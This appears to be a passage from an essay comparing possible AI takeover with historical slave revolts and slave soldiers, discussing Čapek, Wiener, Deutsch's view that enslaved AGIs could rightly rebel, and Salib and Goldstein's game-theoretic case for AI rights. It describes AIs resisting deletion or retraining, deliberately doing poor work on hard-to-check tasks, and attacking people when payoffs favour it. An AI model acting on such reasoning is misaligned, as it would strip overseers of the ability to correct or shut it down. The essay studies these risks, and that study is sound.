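An AI that depended on the people it ruled would be in much the same position as a dictator. Farmers would farm and officials would collect taxes, perhaps without knowing who was giving the orders. In Bales's terms this would be domination. If it lasted, it would also be disenfranchisement, because people would have lost their influence over the direction of civilisation. But the AI would be vulnerable to a strike, as Kapp was, though it might be less vulnerable if it could watch everyone closely enough to stop a strike before it spread.

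If AI ruled people it did not need, a strike would achieve nothing. The nearest human precedents are probably rulers who live on oil revenue and depend less on taxing their subjects. But every human ruler has needed some people, and even these rulers need soldiers, as well as engineers to keep the oil flowing, whom they may hire abroad. People under such an AI might live comfortably or miserably, depending on what it wanted. Bales imagines a future in which people keep most of the Earth while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy, either because the systems care a little about people or because people have weapons that make the Earth not worth attacking. Humanity might flourish there but have no say in most of what civilisation did.

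A gradual loss of control could lead to the same outcome without any seizure of power. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, since they may keep the right to decide, other systems to turn to, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

The prediction that AI will replace people entirely needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki separate extinction from the collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and argue that evidence for one step towards disaster does not support the whole path. People live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt. The history of coups doesn't help explain this, because plotters have always wanted a population to govern.

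Someone who believes that an AI could seize a state as Lenin did therefore accepts that the first kind of danger is real. The other kinds depend on how soon machines can make chips, repair power lines and mine copper without human help. Governments could delay this by reserving some essential work for people, but doing so would become more expensive as robots got cheaper, and countries that feared falling behind their rivals would be tempted to stop.

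## Slave revolts and AI turning on its makers

In *R.U.R.*, a play published in 1920 by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, robots kill nearly everyone and only then discover that they can't do without people. The play introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, the labour that serfs owed their lords, and set the pattern for later stories in which artificial workers turn on their makers. Since then, some writers have compared AI to slaves to warn that it might rebel, and others have used the comparison to argue that a rebellion would be justified.

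### Čapek's robots

In the play, a factory on a remote island makes robots out of artificial flesh and sells them by the million. Its engineers have left out every feeling a worker doesn't need, but occasionally a robot still drops its work and grinds its teeth. Domin, the factory's manager, treats this as a fault and has such robots destroyed. Helena, who came to the island hoping to free the robots, thinks it may be the beginning of a soul. At her request, one of the scientists makes a few hundred of them more like people. Meanwhile, governments use robots as soldiers. A robot called Radius says he wants no master and wants to be a master himself. The robots then unite against humanity and spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do.

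Helena has already burned the only full instructions for making robots. The robots wear out, and Alquist can't rediscover how to make them. They seem certain to die out, until two of them fall in love and the play hints that the couple will have children.

Čapek's robots revolt after their makers give some of them human wants and their owners arm many of them. Domin, who runs the robot factory, plans too late to build a factory in every country and make robots of different colours and languages, so that they would hate one another and never unite again. Slaveholders had relied on similar divisions. Richard Ligon, an Englishman who lived on Barbados in the late 1640s, wrote that the Africans enslaved there had not massacred the settlers because they could not get weapons, feared the settlers' guns, and came from so many parts of Africa that they could not understand one another. Forethought's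 advice to buy military AI from several suppliers also relies on division, though AI systems from different companies can read each other's messages.

### The clever servant

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, thought that the aims of slavery were contradictory. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent enough to help them and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", he wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He supposed that clever Greek philosophers enslaved by duller Romans must often have dominated their masters.

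No revolt takes place in this example, and the master may never notice that he has lost control. Wiener thought machines could gain control in a similar way, by acting faster than people could follow. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. A machine might finish a task long before anyone understood how it was doing it, so criticism would come too late. He imagined a machine that had learned to fight from war games and then won a real war on points while its own nation was destroyed, which it could do without any grievance against its owners.

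Narcissus, a former slave who handled the Roman emperor Claudius's correspondence, became one of the most powerful men in the empire, but his influence had limits. In AD 43 Claudius sent him to persuade a reluctant army to cross the sea to Britain. The soldiers drowned him out by shouting the greeting of the Saturnalia, the festival at which slaves changed places with their masters, and then followed their own general. Narcissus lost everything after Claudius died, and an AI adviser could lose its influence just as suddenly.

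Wiener had earlier used slavery to describe a danger to workers. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, from 1949, he warned the head of the American car workers' union that anyone who competes with slave labour, human or mechanical, must accept the conditions of slave labour. The danger also matters for takeover, because workers replaced by machines can no longer stop a usurper by going on strike.

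### A right to rebel

The physicist David Deutsch thinks some future machines would be entitled to revolt. His essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), in the collection *Possible Minds*, distinguishes today's AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create new explanations. In his view, such a program would be a person. Existing programs are not people, so he sees nothing cruel or wrong in giving humiliating tasks to Apple's assistant Siri.

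Programmers improve a chess engine by narrowing the moves it considers. Deutsch argues that narrowing an AGI's thinking in the same way would be as wrong as raising a child to be incapable of deciding how to live. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin's summary of a talk Deutsch gave, states, "Trying to shackle an AGI's thinking is slavery." He thinks that anyone treated this way would be "morally entitled to rebel", as slaves and victims of brainwashing are, and that some AGIs eventually would rebel.

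He would prevent revolt by giving AGIs full human rights and the same cultural membership as people. Some AGIs would still be criminals, but courts could fine them, and people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He also expects that forcing a mind to pursue a single purpose would make it worse at dealing with surprises, so an enslaved AGI would be a less capable enemy.

Deutsch's essay combines a moral claim with a prediction, but an enslaved AGI might have every right to rebel and never do it. His prediction relies on the behavior of human slaves, most of whom never took up arms.

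### Why revolts were rare and usually failed

The United States had almost four million enslaved people by 1860. Its largest slave revolt, in Louisiana in 1811, involved at most about 500 enslaved people, and militia and soldiers crushed it within days. Nat Turner's rebellion in Virginia in 1831 killed about 55 white people and lasted about two days. Slaveholders had guns, patrols and the support of the state. Anyone who rebelled risked torture and death, and often left a family behind for the masters to punish.

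Informers also stopped revolts before they began. In 1800 a blacksmith named Gabriel planned to seize Richmond, the capital of Virginia. A storm made the roads impassable on the chosen night, and two enslaved men told their owner about the plan. The state hanged Gabriel and about 25 others. Enslaved people resisted much more often by working slowly, breaking tools or running away. An AI could similarly do poor work on purpose on tasks that people find hard to check.

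Even large revolts usually failed. Spartacus and about 70 other gladiators escaped in 73 BC, gathered tens of thousands of followers and defeated several Roman armies, but Rome destroyed them within two years. In Jamaica, up to 60,000 people joined a rising that began at Christmas 1831. The authorities killed more than 500 of them, but the rising helped persuade the British Parliament to vote for abolition in 1833. Defeated rebels could therefore still achieve their aim if enough of the public supported them.

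Revolts were much more common on slave ships. The historian David Richardson estimated in 2001 that as many as one Atlantic slaving voyage in ten had one. That would mean roughly 3,600 revolts across the more than 36,000 known voyages, but documents record only several hundred, so the estimate depends on how many went unrecorded. A typical ship carried about 300 captives and a crew of 30 to 40, many revolts began while the African coast was still near, and the captives had already lost almost everything.

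Few slave revolts succeeded, and captives who seized a ship still had to sail it. In 1839 Africans aboard the *Amistad*, off Cuba, killed the captain and spared two Spaniards to steer them home. The Spaniards sailed towards Africa by day and back towards America at night, until the US Navy captured the ship near Long Island. An AI that needed human engineers would risk similar sabotage, though it would probably understand their work better than the captives understood navigation.

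### What made Saint-Domingue different

Only one slave revolt has founded a lasting state. It began in August 1791, when enslaved people in the north of the French colony of Saint-Domingue started burning the sugar plantations. The colony had about half a million enslaved people, more than eight for every free person. Many had been born in Africa, and some had fought in wars there.

The rebels' enemies could not unite against them. The French Revolution had split the white colonists, who were also fighting free people of colour over civil rights. Spain and Britain went to war with France in 1793, and Spain armed the rebels. French officials needed soldiers and proclaimed the end of slavery that summer, and the government in Paris abolished it in all French colonies in February 1794. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who had become the ablest rebel commander, then changed sides from Spain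 to France and by 1801 ruled the whole colony.

Napoleon Bonaparte sent an army in 1802 to retake the colony. The French invited Louverture to a meeting and captured him there, but yellow fever killed most of their soldiers, and a new war with Britain cut off their reinforcements. The last French forces surrendered in November 1803, and Haiti declared its independence on 1 January 1804.

Numbers alone can't explain why the revolt in Saint-Domingue succeeded, because enslaved people also greatly outnumbered free people in Jamaica, where revolts failed. The masters in Saint-Domingue were divided, foreign powers supplied weapons, and disease destroyed the army that came to restore slavery. Cortés also benefited from divided opponents and outside help when he allied with one of the rival powers in Mexico. An AI uprising would be most dangerous in a similar crisis, if warring governments competed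 for the AI's help.

In December 1791 the leaders of the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue offered to help send most of their followers back to work in return for freedom for a few hundred people at most. The colonial assembly refused to negotiate. The offer suggests that a revolt may begin with demands that a ruler could meet.

### Slave soldiers and the army they controlled

The Mamluks who killed Egypt's sultan in 1250 had a much easier task than the rebels of Saint-Domingue, because they were already the army. Rulers bought boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam, trained them for years as cavalrymen and usually freed them afterward. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub favored them because, before he came to power, most of his free troops had deserted him and his few slave soldiers had stayed. He bought many more, hoping that men with no local family would depend on him alone.

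Sultan al-Salih Ayyub's Mamluks, slave soldiers he had bought and trained, were loyal to him while he lived. He died in November 1249, during an invasion by French crusaders, whom his Mamluks helped to defeat. But they did not transfer their loyalty to his son Turanshah, who began replacing them with his own followers. Men trained together in one household also felt strongly bound to one another. Mamluks went on to rule Egypt until 1517 and kept buying boys to train as their successors.

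Turkish slave soldiers had also killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861, in what is now Iraq. Rulers kept using such troops because they fought well and seemed more reliable than the alternatives. Governments might have the same reasons to automate their armies.

The table compares forms of slavery with the places where AI systems work or might work.

| Enslaved people | What they had | What usually happened | Nearest AI counterpart |
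|---|---|---|---|
| Plantation workers | Numbers and essential labour | Masters crushed their revolts | Many copies doing routine work under supervision |
| Captives on ships | Numbers and little left to lose | They often tried and seldom escaped | A system that expects its developers to delete it |
| Educated household slaves | A master's trust and access to his affairs | They gained influence without rebelling | An assistant in a company or ministry |
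| Slave soldiers | Weapons, training and strong bonds | Some took over the state | An automated army |

Today's AI workforce most resembles the educated household slaves. It writes letters, handles accounts and advises people who may not check its work, but it has no weapons and its owners can stop using it. Wiener's worry fits this workforce better than Čapek's does. If armies replace soldiers with machines, the Mamluks will become the closer comparison. They are the most alarming one because they took power without a crisis as deep as the one in Saint-Domingue.

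### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems some legal rights to prevent conflict. They compare AIs to corporations, which are also non-human and pursue their own goals, rather than to slaves. But they start from the premise that AIs are property, so an owner may delete or retrain a misaligned system at will, and the state will support the owner if the system resists.

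They consider AIs with roughly human abilities, which can anticipate what people will do but aren't strong enough to be sure of winning a fight. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. In each cell, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People leave the AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
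| AIs leave people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people do not attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is therefore better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

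Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect their owners to delete them. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would be enough. Suppose that under this right, AIs get 1,500 and people get 3,500 when people exploit the AIs and the AIs obey. The AIs then prefer obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone. But this works only if obedience gives the AIs more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, which requires a total of more than 4,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could meet both conditions.

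The arrangement also depends on people continuing to exploit the AIs. If people became kinder and left them alone, the AIs would again do better by attacking. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in 1838, similarly observed that a slave with a bad master hopes for a good one and, once he has one, wants to be his own master. But Douglass was describing how hopes grow, whereas the AIs in the model attack because people have lowered their guard.

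### How trade might keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An agreement not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own purposes.

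Suppose an honest trade gives each side 3. Without a court, someone who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing, so nobody trades. If a court can make the cheat pay, cheating brings only 2 and both sides prefer to be honest. A successful attack brings 5,000 but ends trade. If trade continues instead, each side has gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades.

Even in the model, trade does not guarantee peace, because a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore think the law would also signal that people intend to cooperate, much as soldiers can learn from a broadcast what their colleagues are likely to do.

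The calculation leaves out the chance that trading will stop. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later gains less than earlier ones would in general just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only up to a point. If each trade has a chance *r* of being the last,

expected gain from trading = 3 ÷ *r*

The AI's expected income from trading is more than 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06%. If *r* is one in 10,000, the AI can expect 30,000 and should keep the peace. If *r* is one in 1,000, it can expect only 3,000, however many further trades are possible. The payoffs are invented, but the problem is real because developers replace their models every few months, and an AI that expected to be replaced soon would have little reason to protect its future income.

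The right to sue people who destroy it would give an AI a longer future. But that right would make it costly for developers to shut down a model they distrusted, which is what opponents of AI rights fear most. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, argued in late 2025 that people must remain able to switch AI systems off and that granting them rights could prevent this.

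### Whether rights would speed up a loss of control

If AIs could make contracts and own property, they could become rich and spend the money on weapons, influence or computers that made them more capable. Salib and Goldstein take this objection to AI rights seriously, but answer that whether an AI could win a war matters less than whether winning would be worth more to it than continued trade.

In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would get 40% on average, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AIs became strong enough to win nine times out of ten, they could expect 72% from war and people could expect 8%. Both sides could still do better by avoiding war, but people couldn't hope to keep more than 28%. Trade might therefore prevent a war and still leave people with little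 say over the world, which would be a form of disempowerment.

Trade also requires that people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that someone can gain by hiring a person who is worse at a job than they are. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers and keep its chips for more valuable work. If it were short of energy instead, it would do better to seize the power supply, because people would be using the energy it needed. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would not protect people from such an AI, or from one so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

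Salib and Goldstein would limit the danger by attaching duties to the rights they would give AIs. AIs would lose legal protection if they used their wealth to become more able to harm people, and they would have no right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. These limits seem sensible, but someone would have to enforce them against AIs that may be growing richer and more useful. Salib and Goldstein still conclude that such rights, if they make any difference, are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.

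Jamaica provides a partial test of whether granting rights gives both sides a reason to keep the peace. The Maroons, communities of people who had escaped from slavery and their descendants, fought the British for years without either side winning. In 1739 and 1740 they signed treaties that recognised their freedom and gave them land. In return they agreed to send back runaways and help put down revolts, and in 1760 a Maroon marksman killed Tacky, the leader of a major slave rising. Rights did help keep the main peace for more than 50 years, but the treaties harmed people who were still enslaved. When one Maroon town went to war in 1795 and then surrendered, the colony was the stronger side and no longer needed the bargain. It deported more than 500 of the town's people, although the British general had promised they could stay.

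### Bryson's case for keeping machines as property

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson takes nearly the opposite position from Deutsch. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people should not describe robots as persons or make them legally or morally responsible for what they do. People own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots acquire their intelligence. She thinks treating machines as human leads people to misallocate resources and responsibility. For instance, a company might take less care if it could blame an AI for its losses.

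According to *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, Bryson became concerned after seeing that people thought unplugging an unfinished robot with a head and torso would be like killing someone. She chose a provocative title because her earlier attempts to publish the argument under milder ones had attracted little attention.

Bryson's later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, argues that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations. She does not recommend enslaving a machine that is a person. Not building such machines would avoid both the injustice Deutsch describes and Salib and Goldstein's dilemma, if every developer complied. Salib and Goldstein accept that banning dangerous AIs might be wise but doubt that it is feasible, and they ask what to do if such systems appear anyway. Bryson also claims that people determine a robot's goals, but developers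 don't reliably have that much control.

Bryson's use of the word "slave" raises a separate problem, because real people were enslaved. Masters justified slavery partly by regarding people as equipment, and *Sex Robot Matters* (2017) notes, in a passage on robots, that Aristotle called the slave "a living tool". Bryson warns that humanising robots further dehumanises real people. In 2020, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk objected to the whole debate about robot rights. They argued that robots are not the kind of thing that can have or lack rights, and that the debate distracts from people whom AI already harms.

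Comparisons with revolts can also distort history by treating the rebels only as a threat. Someone who studies Saint-Domingue to learn how to prevent an AI uprising sees it from the plantation owners' point of view. The rebels were fighting for their freedom, while an AI that disempowered humanity to protect a badly specified goal would have no comparable claim to sympathy.

### Wants that come from training

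People wanted freedom, safety and their families before anyone enslaved them, and bondage frustrated those wants. An AI has no earlier life, and its aims come from training, so in principle developers could build one that truly wanted only to serve. Whether or not building it was ethical, it would have no motive to revolt. The philosopher Steve Petersen thinks that people could one day create artificial persons, and he has defended designing them to enjoy serving us, against the charge that this would be a new form of slavery. Deutsch would call the same design brainwashing.

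The comparison regains some force if training goes wrong. A system that has learned a somewhat different goal from the intended one has a reason to resist correction, and power would help it resist, as in the argument from instrumental convergence. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models already resist attempts to change their goals. The Mamluks are the closest human case, because their masters took them young and trained them to be loyal. The training succeeded, but it made them loyal to one sultan when the dynasty needed them to be loyal to his heirs as well, and nobody could see the difference until he died.

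Even so, a mistrained AI might have little in common with a human rebel. Freedom gave the people of Saint-Domingue much of what they were fighting for, and their leaders would at first have settled for far less. Freeing an AI whose goal required as much computing power as possible would not stop it from fighting. Deutsch's remedy would therefore work only for an AI that wanted roughly what people want. Language models might come closer to this than other machines, since they learn from human writing, which includes many stories about slaves who demanded their freedom.
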